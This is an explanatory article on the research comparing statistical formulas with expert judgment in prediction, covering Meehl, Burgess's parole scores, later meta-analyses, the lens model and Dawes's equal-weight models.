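# Task conditions under which statistical prediction reliably beats expert judgment

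## What statistical prediction and expert judgment are, and how they are compared

Parole boards, universities and hospitals regularly have to predict whether a prisoner will keep the terms of parole, what grades an applicant will earn, or whether a patient will respond to a treatment. They can use expert judgment, in which a person reviews the information about a case and combines it in their head, or statistical prediction, in which a fixed rule derived from the recorded outcomes of past cases combines the information. Since the 1920s researchers have tried both methods on the same people and counted the errors. The rule has usually done as well as the expert or better, and later reviews of many more studies found the same. How far that finding applies to other tasks depends on what the researchers compared.

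Psychologists, who wrote much of the early literature, called expert judgment "clinical", even when the expert was a college counselor. They called statistical prediction "actuarial", after the insurance tables that use past deaths to estimate future risks. A broader term, mechanical prediction, covers any fixed rule, whatever its origin. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, contrasts statistical rules with the rule for a tax credit, where a hard threshold on income and expenses determines who qualifies. Recht adds that statistical prediction is what people called machine learning a decade ago and now call AI.

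Several formulas in the old studies were mechanical but not statistical in the strict sense. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) describes a scale that Wittman published in 1941 for predicting how schizophrenic patients would respond to electroshock therapy. Wittman set the weights of its 30 items by judgment, based on how often earlier researchers had mentioned each item and how important they had thought it, rather than fitting the weights to the patients' outcomes. The scale put about 81 percent of 343 patients in the right outcome group, while the hospital's psychiatrists put about 45 percent in the right group. The staff also rated the outcomes, which if anything should have favored their own forecasts.

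### Collecting information and combining it

Some of Wittman's items were close to plain fact, such as how long the psychosis had lasted. Others were highly interpretive, such as whether the patient had an "anal-erotic" or an "oral-erotic" character, and only someone with psychiatric training could have filled them in. The scale still depended on psychiatrists for some of the observations, but it replaced them in turning those observations into a forecast.

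The dispute concerns only how information is combined. Collecting information means interviewing, testing, observing and recording, and people may do all of it. Combining it means reaching a prediction from the collected facts. An expert and a formula can start from the same interview notes if someone has turned the notes into ratings the formula can use. A study that gave the formula blood tests and the doctor only a conversation would show that blood tests are informative, but not whether the formula or the doctor combines information better.

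### Measuring accuracy

Researchers call the recorded outcome the criterion, and each piece of information used to predict it a cue. In a parole study, the cues might be a man's age and offense, and the criterion might be the official record of whether he broke parole.

When the criterion has only two values, the simplest measure of accuracy is the hit rate, the share of predictions that come true. It can mislead when one outcome is much more common than the other. If 90 of every 100 parolees succeed, someone who predicts success for everybody has a hit rate of 90 percent without distinguishing those who will succeed from those who will fail. A hit rate should therefore be compared with the hit rate from always predicting the more common outcome. It also helps to calculate separately how often predictions of success and predictions of failure are right.

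For outcomes measured on a scale, such as grades, researchers mostly report the correlation between predictions and outcomes. A correlation of 1 means that the two lie exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 means that they have no linear relation. The squared correlation is the share of the variation in outcomes that the predictions account for.

A study that Theodore Sarbin published in 1943 shows the measure at work. The students were 162 freshmen who entered the arts college of the University of Minnesota in 1939, and the criterion was their grades at the end of the first quarter. A clerk made the statistical predictions by putting two numbers for each student into an equation of this form:

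predicted grade = a + b₁ × (high school rank) + b₂ × (aptitude test score)

The equation's constants came from an earlier group of students. Five counselors, four of them with doctorates, made the expert predictions. They had both of the clerk's numbers, along with further test scores, an interest inventory, a personality inventory, an eight-page form the student had filled out, an interviewer's notes and their own interview with the student. According to extracts from Paul Meehl's 1954 book in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, the counselors' predictions for the women correlated 0.69 with grades and the clerk's 0.70. For the men, the correlations were 0.35 and 0.45, so the counselors' predictions accounted for about 12 percent of the variation in grades and the equation's for about 20 percent. Meehl's book treats the two methods as not significantly different.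 Grove and Meehl later called the men's gap significant, though with 73 men a gap of that size could easily be chance. Either way, the counselors did not predict grades better than the equation, even with the extra information.

### Testing on fresh cases

A statistical rule fits the cases it was derived from better than it will fit new ones, because it reflects accidental patterns in those cases as well as real ones. For example, the left-handed men in the original group may have happened to do well, a pattern that won't repeat in other groups. Cross-validation tests the rule on cases that weren't used to derive it, so it gives a more reliable measure of the rule's accuracy. Sarbin's equation, whose constants came from an earlier group, passed this kind of test.

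Another study in Meehl's review shows the size of the drop. Skilled case readers rated a set of factors from the record of a client's first interview, and a crude index combined the ratings to predict "movement", roughly how far the client would progress. The index's predictions correlated 0.62 with movement in the group used to build it and 0.52 in a new group of 47. Three of the same readers also made their own forecasts from the same interviews, but these had no validity, and the readers did not agree with one another. Since an index built from their ratings worked, the readers could evidently see the relevant factors in an interview but failed to combine them into a valid forecast.

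### Burgess and the Illinois parolees

The earliest comparison of the two methods that Grove and Meehl know of grew out of an argument about parole records. In 1923 Sam Warner published a study of 680 prisoners from the Massachusetts Reformatory, with about sixty items of information on each, and concluded that hardly any of it would help a parole board choose whom to release. Hornell Hart reexamined Warner's tables and disagreed. Each item was a weak guide on its own, but Hart thought a board could combine them into a score and look up how earlier prisoners with that score had done on parole. Vold (1931), in *Prediction Methods and Parole*, credits the sociologist Ernest Burgess with first putting the idea into practice, in a 1928 report on parole in Illinois.

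Burgess took the files of 1,000 men from each of three institutions, classified every man on 21 factors, including offense, previous record, age and work history, and calculated the share of each class that had violated parole. A man scored one on a factor if his class had a violation rate below the average for his institution, and zero otherwise. At Joliet prison the average was 28.4 percent. Men with regular work (12.2 percent) or irregular work (24.3 percent) therefore scored one for work history, while men with only casual work (30.3 percent) or none (44.4 percent) scored zero. A man's total score was the sum of his 21 factor scores, all weighted equally.

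Some of the cues were less precise than the arithmetic. One of them, "social type", included the classes hobo, ne'er-do-well, farm boy and drug addict. Vold pointed out that one man could be several of these at once, and doubted that a second person would have sorted 1,000 files the same way.

The count was crude, but it separated the men by how often they violated parole. Schuessler (1955), in *Parole Prediction*, reprints the table for the 1,000 men from Joliet. One of the 68 men with 16 points or more violated parole, compared with 19 of the 25 with two to four points. The violation rate rose at every step down the scale.

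Burgess also had forecasts from prison psychiatrists, who classed men as likely to succeed, likely to violate parole, or doubtful. (Grove and Meehl mention three psychiatrists, but Meehl's book and Recht give figures for two.) Comparing a score with a yes-or-no forecast requires a cutoff. The percentages in Meehl's book match a cutoff of seven points, while Recht uses ten. Of the 890 men who scored seven or more, 681 did not violate parole, and of the 110 who scored lower, 76 violated it.

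| Who predicts | Right when predicting success | Right when predicting violation | Cases covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| One psychiatrist | 85% | 30% | Doubtful cases left out |
| Another psychiatrist | 80% | 51% | Doubtful cases left out |
| Score, cutoff at 7 points | 76% | 69% | All |
| Score, cutoff at 10 points | 86% | 51% | All |
| Success for everyone | about 71.5% | – | All |

With a cutoff of seven, the score does slightly worse than the psychiatrists on success and far better on violation. With a cutoff of ten, it equals or beats both psychiatrists on both measures. The two rows use the same men and the same points, so part of what looks like skill here is due only to the choice of cutoff.

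The improvement in the bottom row is modest. Predicting success for all 1,000 men would have produced 285 errors, and the score with its cutoff at seven produced 243, about 15 percent fewer. That was typical of the period. Schuessler cites a 1949 analysis by Lloyd Ohlin and Otis Dudley Duncan in which 22 published tables, mostly of this kind, reduced error by 16 percent on average. Burgess's score did not reduce errors further because most prisoners scored in the middle of the scale, where violation rates were close to the average. It could predict at least as well as the psychiatrists and still leave most of the uncertainty about any one man.

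### Meehl's question

Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, gathered such studies in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, the 1954 book that gave the field its name. As Recht restates it, Meehl's question was whether statistical rules or clinicians predict more accurately, given a fixed collection of data and a small set of possible outcomes. *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), a journal article on Meehl's work, credits him with moving that question to the center of applied psychology and defending it against people who thought it was not a real question.

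In 1942 the personality psychologist Gordon Allport argued that even if 80 percent of delinquents from broken homes offend again, it does not follow that a particular delinquent from a broken home has an 80 percent chance of doing so. In Allport's view, he is certain to offend or certain not to, and the causes are in his own life, not in a table about other people. The epidemiologist Bradford Hill met the same complaint from doctors, who said that every patient is unique. Hill replied in 1952 that this would be just as good a reason to ignore a doctor's experience, which also consists of other patients. His reply does not refute Allport on causes, but it does settle the practical point, because both methods use past cases and one can ask which uses them better. Meehl allowed that a clinician might notice a rare fact that no formula includes, such as a broken leg, but held that predictions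 based on such facts have to be counted with all the others.

Meehl counted between 16 and 20 studies, depending on how strict the criteria for inclusion are. In all but one, the statistical predictions were about as accurate as the clinicians' or more accurate. Meehl had scored a study in the clinicians' favor, but he and Grove later called it a tie because its statistics were inflated.

In many of these comparisons, statistical prediction is about as accurate as expert judgment. At Harvard in 1936, Henry Chauncey had three members of the freshman dean's office predict the grades of 100 entering students, and compared their predictions with those of an equation that used two cues. All four sets of predictions correlated with grades in the 0.60s, and the equation ranked second. The equation also cost much less than having staff make the predictions.

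Meehl declined to state a general law from this tally and asked for research into the kinds of situations in which each method does better. Little was known about how skilled the clinicians in these studies were, and only five studies scored them individually, so the averages in the others could have hidden a gifted forecaster. One study that did score individuals, by Melton, had 14 counselors predict the grades of 543 freshmen. Eleven were less accurate than the equation, and three were more accurate by negligible margins. Meehl thought it would take repeated testing to tell whether a clinician who did better than the equation was skilled or lucky. The studies also covered a narrow range of outcomes. All but one predicted success in training or schooling, a return to crime, or recovery from a major psychosis.

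Meehl hoped to relieve clinicians of one part of their job, not to abolish them. According to Recht, he thought their expertise was indispensable for open-ended questions, which have no short list of possible answers. Someone also has to watch a patient's behavior and record it before any rule can use it.

### What makes a comparison fair

In *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment*, a 1989 article in *Science*, Meehl and the psychologists Robyn Dawes and David Faust set two conditions for a fair comparison. The expert and the formula must use the same data, and researchers must test the formula on cases that weren't used to develop it.

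Researchers have often departed from the rule about equal data, nearly always in the expert's favor. Grove and Meehl found that in most of the studies they collected, the clinicians had all the formula's data and more, and that in none did the formula have more. This advantage doesn't weaken a finding that the formula won or tied, but it casts doubt on a win for the expert, who may simply have had more information. Grove and Meehl also excluded studies in which the experts could skip difficult cases while the formula had to predict them all.

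Testing a formula on the cases used to build it favors the formula, and Meehl acknowledged that some of the studies in the 1954 book did this. Burgess's study is one of them. Grove and Meehl consider the problem minor, partly because they say expert opinion had already settled which factors counted in a prisoner's favor. Vold and Schuessler both say instead that Burgess based the points on the violation rates of the same men he then scored. The work-record figures support their account, since irregular work earned a point and casual work did not only because the prison's average violation rate fell between the rates for those two groups. The formula's accuracy is probably inflated only slightly, because the study covered 1,000 men and used no fitted weights. That inflation has to be weighed against the psychiatrists' freedom to leave an unknown number of men in the doubtful column, which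 helped them by an amount that nobody can now work out.

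## What the comparison studies found, and which tasks they covered

In the half-century after Meehl's book, researchers made many more comparisons. Several teams pooled them in meta-analyses, converting the results to a common scale to look for patterns across studies. The pooled results extend Meehl's finding to a much wider range of predictions about people, but they all leave out some kinds of task that such studies could never have included.

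### Grove's 136 studies

The main review is *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), by William Grove, David Zald and colleagues. They collected English-language studies from the 1920s onward that tested predictions of human behavior or health, including diagnoses, and left out forecasts of anything else, such as the weather or stock prices. Each study had to report the accuracy of at least one expert judgment and at least one mechanical prediction of the same outcome, in the same people or in comparable groups. The mechanical prediction could come from a regression equation, an actuarial table, a computer program or a simple sum of points like Burgess's.

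Some studies reported hit rates and others correlations, so Grove and colleagues converted the figures to one scale and subtracted the experts' accuracy from the formula's. They counted a difference of at least 0.1 as a win. By that standard, the formula won in 63 studies (46 percent), the expert won in 8 (6 percent), and the two were nearly equal in 65 (48 percent). On average, the formulas were about 10 percent more accurate, and their wins were more often lopsided than the experts'.

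These counts depend on the cutoff, which some later summaries misstate. For hit rates, the cutoff of 0.1 on the scale is about 9 to 10 percentage points. Recht gives it as five, which makes the 65 near-ties look closer than they were. A study in which a formula was right for 68 percent of patients and a doctor for 60 percent counted as a near-tie. A hospital that sees thousands of patients a year might care about a gap of that size, whether the gap favors the formula or the doctor.

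Grove and colleagues also looked for circumstances that changed the size of the gap. Experts with more training or experience did no better against the formulas than experts with less. The formulas led by more when the experts had interview data. Studies with interviews may have differed from the rest in other ways, so this doesn't prove that interviews mislead people, but it gives no support to the common belief that meeting someone reveals what the file leaves out.

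In seven of the eight studies that the experts won, they had more data than the formula. Extra data can't be enough on its own for experts to win, because they had it in most of the 136 studies. Grove and Meehl, who discussed the collection in 1996, found nothing else that the eight studies had in common and attributed the experts' wins to chance combined with the additional data. Eight studies are too few to test a better explanation.

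### Counseling, hiring and admissions

Grove and colleagues accepted any mechanical rule, so their result leaves some doubt about statistical rules in particular. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project*, a 2006 review by Stefanía Ægisdóttir, Michael White and colleagues, concentrated on statistical rules. It covered predictions by mental health practitioners and drew on 67 studies from 56 years of research. The strictest selection of studies yielded 48 comparisons. Recht reports that 52 percent of these favored the formula, 38 percent showed similar accuracy and 10 percent favored the practitioner. These proportions are close to Grove's, so handmade scales like Wittman's can't account for the pattern.

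In the same selection, statistical prediction was 13 percent more accurate. If that is a relative gain, as the wording suggests, it would raise a 60 percent hit rate to about 68 percent, not 73. Ægisdóttir and colleagues also found more variation than Grove's team had, with the advantage changing with the kind of prediction, the setting, the type of formula and the amount of information available to each side.

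Many employers and universities, which make large numbers of such predictions, still prefer to weigh each applicant "holistically". *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) pooled 17 studies with 25 separate samples of workers or students. The experts knew the jobs and organizations well, and many had more information about the applicants than the formula used. The average correlations between predictions and outcomes were as follows.

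| Outcome | Formula | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Advancement at work | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in job training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic outcomes, such as completing a degree | 0.47 | 0.46 |

The formulas accounted for about 19 percent of the variation in job performance between workers, and the experts' judgments for about 8 percent. Kuncel and colleagues estimate that when an employer hires 30 percent of applicants, combining the data by judgment instead of by formula reduces the selection system's contribution to the share of good hires by about a quarter.

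The near-tie in the last row depends heavily on one study of only 38 students, in which the faculty's ratings correlated 0.74 with the outcome, against 0.54 for the formula. It is the only one of the 25 samples in which the experts had the higher correlation, and the faculty had some achievement data that the formula didn't use. Without this study, the experts' average in that row drops to about 0.38.

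Other figures in the review probably overstate the formulas' advantage. In one sample of 35 Black employees, job performance correlated 0.78 with a regression equation's predictions and 0.35 with the assessors'. An equation with several cues can fit 35 people closely by chance. When Kuncel and colleagues applied their strictest correction for this kind of overfitting, the formulas' lead disappeared for two of the five outcomes, though the experts didn't lead on either. In another sample, the formula's correlation and the experts' came from two different meta-analyses, so the two methods weren't compared on the same people.

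The reviews also overlap, so their agreement doesn't count as several independent confirmations. Sarbin's Minnesota freshmen, for example, were already in Meehl's book and make up two of Kuncel's 25 samples.

### Recent evidence on offenders and jurors

Researchers have compared the two methods longest on predictions of crime, but much of that evidence is poor. Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues (2021), in *Do Structured Risk Assessments Predict Violent, Any, and Sexual Offending Better Than Unstructured Judgment?*, examined nine earlier reviews and the 46 studies of expert judgment behind them. All nine reviews had concluded that structured assessments predict better, but none had directly compared risk assessment tools with expert judgment. Two-thirds of the studies dated from the 1980s or earlier, and 89 percent had serious methodological flaws. Many treated a legal or administrative decision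 as an expert's prediction, even though a board may keep someone in prison for reasons unrelated to the risk of another offense.

The same group then carried out the missing comparison and registered its methods in advance, which makes it harder to choose an analysis after seeing the results. In *Are Risk Assessment Tools More Accurate Than Unstructured Judgments*, Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues (2025) found 31 studies that tested both methods, covering 45,673 risk judgments. Total scores on the tools predicted violent offending, sexual offending and offending of any kind significantly better than the experts did. The result held after they accounted for the studies' risk of bias, and across different populations, settings and ways of measuring the outcome. For predictions about offenders, this is much stronger evidence than the older reviews provided.

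The experts in that comparison judged without a set procedure. Since the 1990s, forensic psychologists have used structured professional judgment, in which an evaluator rates a standard list of risk factors and then judges the overall risk without adding up the ratings. Palo Alto University's *What Do Recent Meta-Analyses Reveal About the Comparison of Structured Professional Judgment* describes three reviews from 2008 to 2012 in which this method predicted about as well as actuarial scores. One review covered 68 studies and 25,980 people.

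If that is right, experts may lose little accuracy by making the final judgment themselves, provided they have all rated the same well-chosen factors first. In Meehl's review, however, the case readers' ratings predicted outcomes when combined in an index, but their own forecasts failed. The evidence for structured judgment is also less direct than Viljoen's, because it comes largely from comparing results across studies rather than from testing both methods on the same cases. Palo Alto University also cites a 2013 finding that designers of risk tools of either type reported about twice the predictive validity that independent researchers did.

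Formulas have a weaker record in medical diagnosis, where the few studies that directly compared prediction rules with doctors' judgment rarely found the rules better. Usually one method missed fewer sick patients and the other correctly cleared more healthy ones, mainly because the two used different thresholds for calling a patient ill. The choice of cutoff in Burgess's table posed the same problem.

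*Predicting Juror Predisposition Using Machine Learning* (Murthy, Krishnamaneni and colleagues, 2026) compared a statistical model with jury consultants, a kind of expert the older studies seldom covered. American lawyers with rich clients sometimes hire these consultants for advice on which potential jurors to reject. In the experiment, people recruited online to act as jurors filled out a questionnaire on their background, experiences and attitudes, read a summary of a wrongful termination case and gave a verdict. Three professional consultants read the questionnaires and case materials and predicted which side each juror would favor, without seeing the verdicts or one another's predictions. The researchers trained a random forest, a program that combines the votes of many decision trees, on the questionnaires and verdicts of 273 jurors, then used it to predict the verdicts of another 137.

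The consultants' majority vote was right for 69.3 percent of the 137 jurors, and the program was right for 81.8 percent. Predicting the more common verdict for everyone would have been right for about 57 percent. The consultants therefore had some skill, but the program's improvement over that baseline was about twice theirs. The program had a large advantage, because it had learned from 273 verdicts in the same case. Lawyers preparing for a real trial have no such data. The consultants also couldn't question anyone in person. The experiment shows that a questionnaire contains information that professionals fail to use. It is much less clear how much of the program's lead would remain in a courtroom, where the case is new.

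### What all the studies had in common

A meta-analysis can estimate how much a feature of a task matters only if that feature varies between studies. Grove and colleagues could estimate the effect of interview data because only some of the experts had it. Every task in their collection had a fixed outcome, so they couldn't test what happens when a task has none.

A study can compare an expert's accuracy with a formula's only if both predict the same thing. Kuncel and colleagues, for instance, required correlations with "the same exact criterion". Someone must also have recorded the outcomes, so that the predictions can be checked. And there must be many similar cases, because one success or failure is almost no evidence of a method's accuracy, and a statistical rule has to be derived from past cases. Since every study had to meet these conditions, pooling the studies cannot show how much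 the formulas' success depends on them.

Researchers sometimes narrow a task to meet the requirements. Murthy and colleagues let their jurors find for neither side but left those who did so out of the analysis, because the consultants and the program could give only two answers. Sarbin's counselors predicted only grades. A counselor may also help a student work out what to study and why, but that work produces no number that Sarbin could have included in the comparison.

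Recht adds that there must be few possible outcomes and that the information must be machine-readable. Recht calls the contest "a rigged game" because researchers have already turned the problem into one that a machine can solve. That is a fair description of how the tasks were chosen, but it is too strong for the results, because experts rarely predicted better than the formula even though the rules allowed them to.

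Some of the conditions, such as the number of cases, did vary in degree. The smallest sample in Kuncel's review had 30 students, while Viljoen's 31 studies averaged well over a thousand judgments each. In principle, a review could test whether formulas do better when they have more cases to learn from, but it could not extend that comparison to a decision that someone will make only once. The missing evidence doesn't favor the experts, because without a recorded outcome no one can measure their skill either, and they may be doing badly without anyone noticing.

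In their 1989 article, Dawes, Faust and Meehl argued that the formula's advantage was probably general and would extend to many tasks that nobody had yet studied. They thought so because there were by then nearly 100 comparative studies, and the formula had at least tied in almost all of them. They treated the studies as repeated samples from a universe of judgment tasks, but admitted that nobody knows exactly what that universe contains or can say precisely how representative the samples are. Meehl had already written in 1986, in a passage that Recht quotes, that no other controversy in social science had "such a large body of qualitatively diverse studies coming out so uniformly".

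The argument for statistical prediction has held up well for tasks like those it was originally about. Since 1989, researchers have found the same advantage over expert judgment in new comparisons involving job applicants, offenders and mock jurors. Someone who has a few hundred past cases with recorded outcomes has good reason to expect that a formula would at least match the staff's predictions.

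The studies covered students, patients, prisoners and employees, but they all had an agreed outcome, a record of it and many cases to count. The number of studies can't make up for that uniformity. A hundred drug trials in adults, all with the same result, would still not show what the drug does in infants. Dawes, Faust and Meehl described their scope as diagnosing people and predicting their behavior, and they thought the research could answer whether an actuarial procedure developed for a particular task would do at least as well as the clinician. That question assumes someone can develop the procedure, so for a task with no agreed outcome or no past cases to learn from, the studies provide no estimate of which method would do better.

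## Consistency and weighting: why formulas win

An expert may lose to a formula because they give some cues too much weight and others too little, or because they weigh the cues sensibly on the whole but apply the weights differently from one case to the next. These faults have different remedies, and one may matter much more than the other in a given task. Psychologists separate them with the lens model, which goes back to Egon Brunswik and treats the cues as a lens between the expert and the outcome. The model uses the same kind of equation to describe how the cues relate to the outcome and how they relate to the expert's judgments.

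### The lens model equation

Suppose an admissions officer predicts the grades of several hundred students from their test scores, school marks and letters of recommendation, all coded as numbers. A researcher can fit a linear equation, a weighted sum like Sarbin's, to the grades the students later earned. The researcher can also fit a linear equation to the officer's predictions, using the same cues. Neither equation will fit perfectly. In 1964 Ledyard Tucker published a formula that ties the officer's accuracy to these two equations and to what they leave unexplained:

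r = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1 − Re²)·√(1 − Rs²)

The officer's accuracy, r, is the correlation between the predictions and the actual grades. The other terms are correlations too.

- Re is the correlation between the actual grades and the best linear equation for them. It measures environmental validity, or how strongly the available cues are related to the outcome, whoever does the predicting. Lens model researchers call it environmental predictability.
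- Rs is the correlation between the officer's predictions and the linear equation fitted to them. It measures consistency, and equals 1 if the officer applies the same weights to every student.
- G is the correlation between the two equations' predictions. It measures how well the officer's weights match the right ones.
- C is the correlation between what the two equations leave unexplained. It is positive if the officer knows something that the linear model misses, such as a fact that nobody coded or a combination of cues that matters more than their sum.

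Suppose Re is 0.6, G is 0.8 and Rs is 0.7. The table shows how accurate the officer, with and without extra knowledge, and two formulas would be. One of the formulas is a model of the judge, which is fitted to the officer's own past predictions instead of to the grades.

| Who predicts | Calculation | Correlation with outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Officer, no extra knowledge (C = 0) | 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.7 | 0.34 |
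| Model of the officer | 0.8 × 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Officer, some extra knowledge (C = 0.3) | 0.34 + 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Best linear formula | 0.6 | 0.60 |

The model of the officer uses the officer's imperfect weights but applies them consistently, which raises accuracy from 0.34 to 0.48. Better weights raise it further, to 0.60. The officer with extra knowledge is more accurate than the model, which cannot include that knowledge, but less accurate than the best formula. The officer would need a C of about 0.46 to match that formula.

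Calling Rs "consistency" assumes that a consistent judge would follow a linear rule. An officer who followed a fixed but nonlinear rule, such as rejecting anyone with a very low score on any cue, would be consistent but still have an Rs below 1. Some evidence suggests that inconsistency is the more common reason. Goldberg (1970), reviewing ten years of research in *Man versus Model of Man*, reported that for many kinds of clinical decision a linear equation predicts a judge's responses about as well as the judge's own reliability allows, so a fixed nonlinear rule could explain little of the remaining variation.

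### Goldberg's clinicians and the models of them

Lewis Goldberg, a psychologist in Oregon, had the data to calculate every term. Meehl had collected the personality-test profiles of 861 psychiatric patients from seven hospitals and clinics, and had asked 29 clinical psychologists to rate each profile from least to most psychotic. A profile consisted of 11 scores from the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a long questionnaire. The criterion was whether the patient's diagnosis was psychosis, which involves losing contact with reality, or neurosis, which doesn't. Clinicians believed that the diagnosis depended on patterns among the scores, in which case a weighted sum should have done badly.

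In Goldberg's first analysis, in 1965, clinicians judged whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. The average clinician was right for 62 percent of the patients and the best for 67 percent. A rule that added three test scores and subtracted two others was right for 70 percent. About 47 percent of the patients were psychotic, so calling everyone neurotic would have been right for 53 percent.

Meehl had wondered whether a clinician who beat a formula was skilled or lucky, and the results from the seven sites partly test this. At three sites, the most accurate clinician's ratings correlated more highly with the diagnoses than the rule did, and at one, even the average clinician beat the rule (0.43 to 0.39). But the most accurate clinician differed from site to site. Over all 861 patients, the best of the 29 clinicians had a correlation of 0.39, compared with 0.44 for the rule.

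In the 1970 article, Goldberg fitted a separate equation to each clinician's ratings, without using the diagnoses, and then checked how well each equation predicted the diagnoses. For 25 of the 29 clinicians (Dawes later gave the number as 26), the equation was more accurate than the clinician. When Goldberg built the equations from only a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, they were still more accurate in 72 percent of the comparisons.

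The margin was small. On average the clinicians' ratings correlated 0.28 with the diagnoses and their models' predictions 0.31. The lens model equation shows why. The difference between a model and its judge is

G·Re·(1 − Rs) − C·√(1 − Re²)·√(1 − Rs²)

so the model gains whatever inconsistency cost the judge, and loses whatever the judge knew beyond the linear equation. For the average clinician, Re was 0.46, G 0.68, Rs 0.77 and C 0.08. Removing the inconsistency was worth about 0.07, and giving up the extra knowledge cost a little under 0.05. The clinicians were therefore partly right to believe that they saw more than a weighted sum could express. They saw too little to make up for their own unsteadiness.

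Averaging the ratings of all 29 clinicians also reduced the inconsistency, because one person's lapses tend to cancel another's, but it required all 29 to read every profile. The averaged rating correlated 0.35 with the diagnoses, better than the typical model, and an equation fitted to the averaged rating did slightly worse than the rating itself. This is what one would expect if inconsistency was a large part of the problem, since averaging had already removed most of it.

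Goldberg intended models of judges for settings with no usable record of outcomes, such as a suicide prevention center whose staff only occasionally learn what happened to a caller. In such settings, nobody can check whether the model does better than the staff. Goldberg assumed it would, because models did better where outcomes could be checked.

### Random and equal weights

One explanation for these results, which Dawes had argued for in 1971, was that experts have sound principles but follow them poorly, and that a model extracts the principles from their erratic behavior. If so, the experts' weights should predict better than random ones. Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, described a computer test of this by an assistant. The assistant put all the cues on a common scale, turned each one so that a higher value pointed toward a higher outcome,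 and drew positive weights at random to produce 10,000 formulas for each prediction task. On average, these formulas did about as well as the models of the experts, and often better. Dawes wrote "I was wrong" about his 1971 explanation.

Dawes and Bernard Corrigan published the comparison in 1974. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, a 1979 article by Dawes, gives the average correlations with the outcome shown below. The last column gives the cross-validated accuracy of regression weights.

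| Task | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression, new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis, 29 clinicians | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Illinois graduate students' grades, 80 Illinois students judging | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, 41 Oregon students judging | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings of Oregon graduate students, admissions committee judging | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
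| Values that experimenters assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – |

Equal weights beat the judges and the models of the judges in all five rows. In the fourth row, the correlation for the committee's judgments is very imprecise because it comes from only 23 of the 111 students. The committee's rating scale had changed from year to year, so the other students couldn't be included. The other rows don't have this problem.

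These results count against the idea that experts have especially good weights, but not against consistency as a cause, because a formula with random weights is also perfectly consistent. Any linear formula has an Rs of 1, so its accuracy is G times Re, and dividing its accuracy by Re gives G, the quality of its weights. In Goldberg's data, G is about 0.67 for the clinicians' models, 0.65 for random weights and 0.74 for equal weights. Once the direction of each score was set, the clinicians' training gave them weights hardly better than random ones.

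Kahneman and Klein argue in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* that the only plausible explanation for the success of models of judges is that human judgments are noisy enough to substantially reduce their validity. The arithmetic of the lens model implies that these models can outperform the judges only if the judges are somewhat inconsistent. It is harder to defend the claim that the reduction is substantial for Goldberg's clinicians, who would have gained more from perfect weights than from perfect consistency.

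*Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency* (Yu and Kuncel, 2020) separates the two causes more directly, using records of 847 candidates for management jobs at two companies. Psychologists with doctorates had rated each candidate on seven dimensions, such as leadership and communication, then combined the ratings in their heads into an overall score. Yu and Kuncel combined the seven ratings using random positive weights instead. In one simulation, they drew one set of weights and applied it to every candidate. In the other, they drew new weights for each candidate, as an extremely inconsistent judge might. They ran each simulation 10,000 times and compared the results with supervisors' later ratings of job performance.

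Applying the same random weights to every candidate reliably predicted performance better than the psychologists did. In two of the three samples, the psychologists were only about as accurate as random weights that changed with every candidate. This fits the view that they combined the ratings very inconsistently, but accuracy alone can't prove it, because a psychologist who was consistently swayed by something irrelevant, such as a candidate's charm, could have been just as inaccurate.

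### Why the exact weights matter so little

Suppose the right formula for combining two unrelated cues on the same scale is X + 2Y, but someone doubles the wrong weight and uses 2X + Y. The two formulas' predictions still correlate at 0.80. If X and Y correlate at 0.5, as test scores and school marks might, the predictions correlate at 0.93. Decision researchers call this a flat maximum, meaning that accuracy falls slowly as the weights move away from the best ones.

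Adding up cues also does more than one might expect from their individual strength. If k cues each correlate v with the outcome on average, and m with one another, their unweighted sum correlates

k·v / √(k + k(k − 1)·m)

with the outcome. Four cues that each correlate only 0.3 with the outcome and 0.2 with one another give a sum that correlates 0.47. If they overlap more and correlate 0.6 with one another, the sum reaches only 0.36. Hart's proposal for the Massachusetts parole records relied on this effect.

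A weighted sum can also approximate relations that are not sums. In the ellipse experiment, the values came from a formula that multiplied size, elongation and grayness in pairs. People saw the right answer after every trial, but a plain sum still predicted the values better than they did. The sum works because an increase in any feature raises the value, whatever the other features are. Dawes thought most cues in these studies behave this way. For example, a higher score on a paranoia scale makes psychosis more likely whatever the scores on the other scales. Measurement error also helps the linear formula. Suppose patients belong to one group if they are above a threshold on both of two scales, and to another group otherwise. If the scales are exact, the best boundary between the groups is a right angle. As the scales become less exact, the best boundary bends into a curve that is close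 to a straight line.

### When equal weights work

Dawes and Corrigan wrote that the trick is to "know what variables to look at and then know how to add". The first half is demanding, and only people can do it. Someone has to pick cues that bear on the outcome and know whether higher values of each predict a higher or lower outcome. That direction must stay the same whatever the values of the other cues. The cues must also be put on a common scale, because adding a test score of 700 to a grade average of 3.5 would in effect ignore the grades. Once the cues are scored so that higher values all predict a higher outcome, they shouldn't be negatively correlated with one another. If X and Y in the example above correlated −0.5, the predictions of the right and wrong formulas would correlate only 0.50, and the choice of weights would matter a lot.

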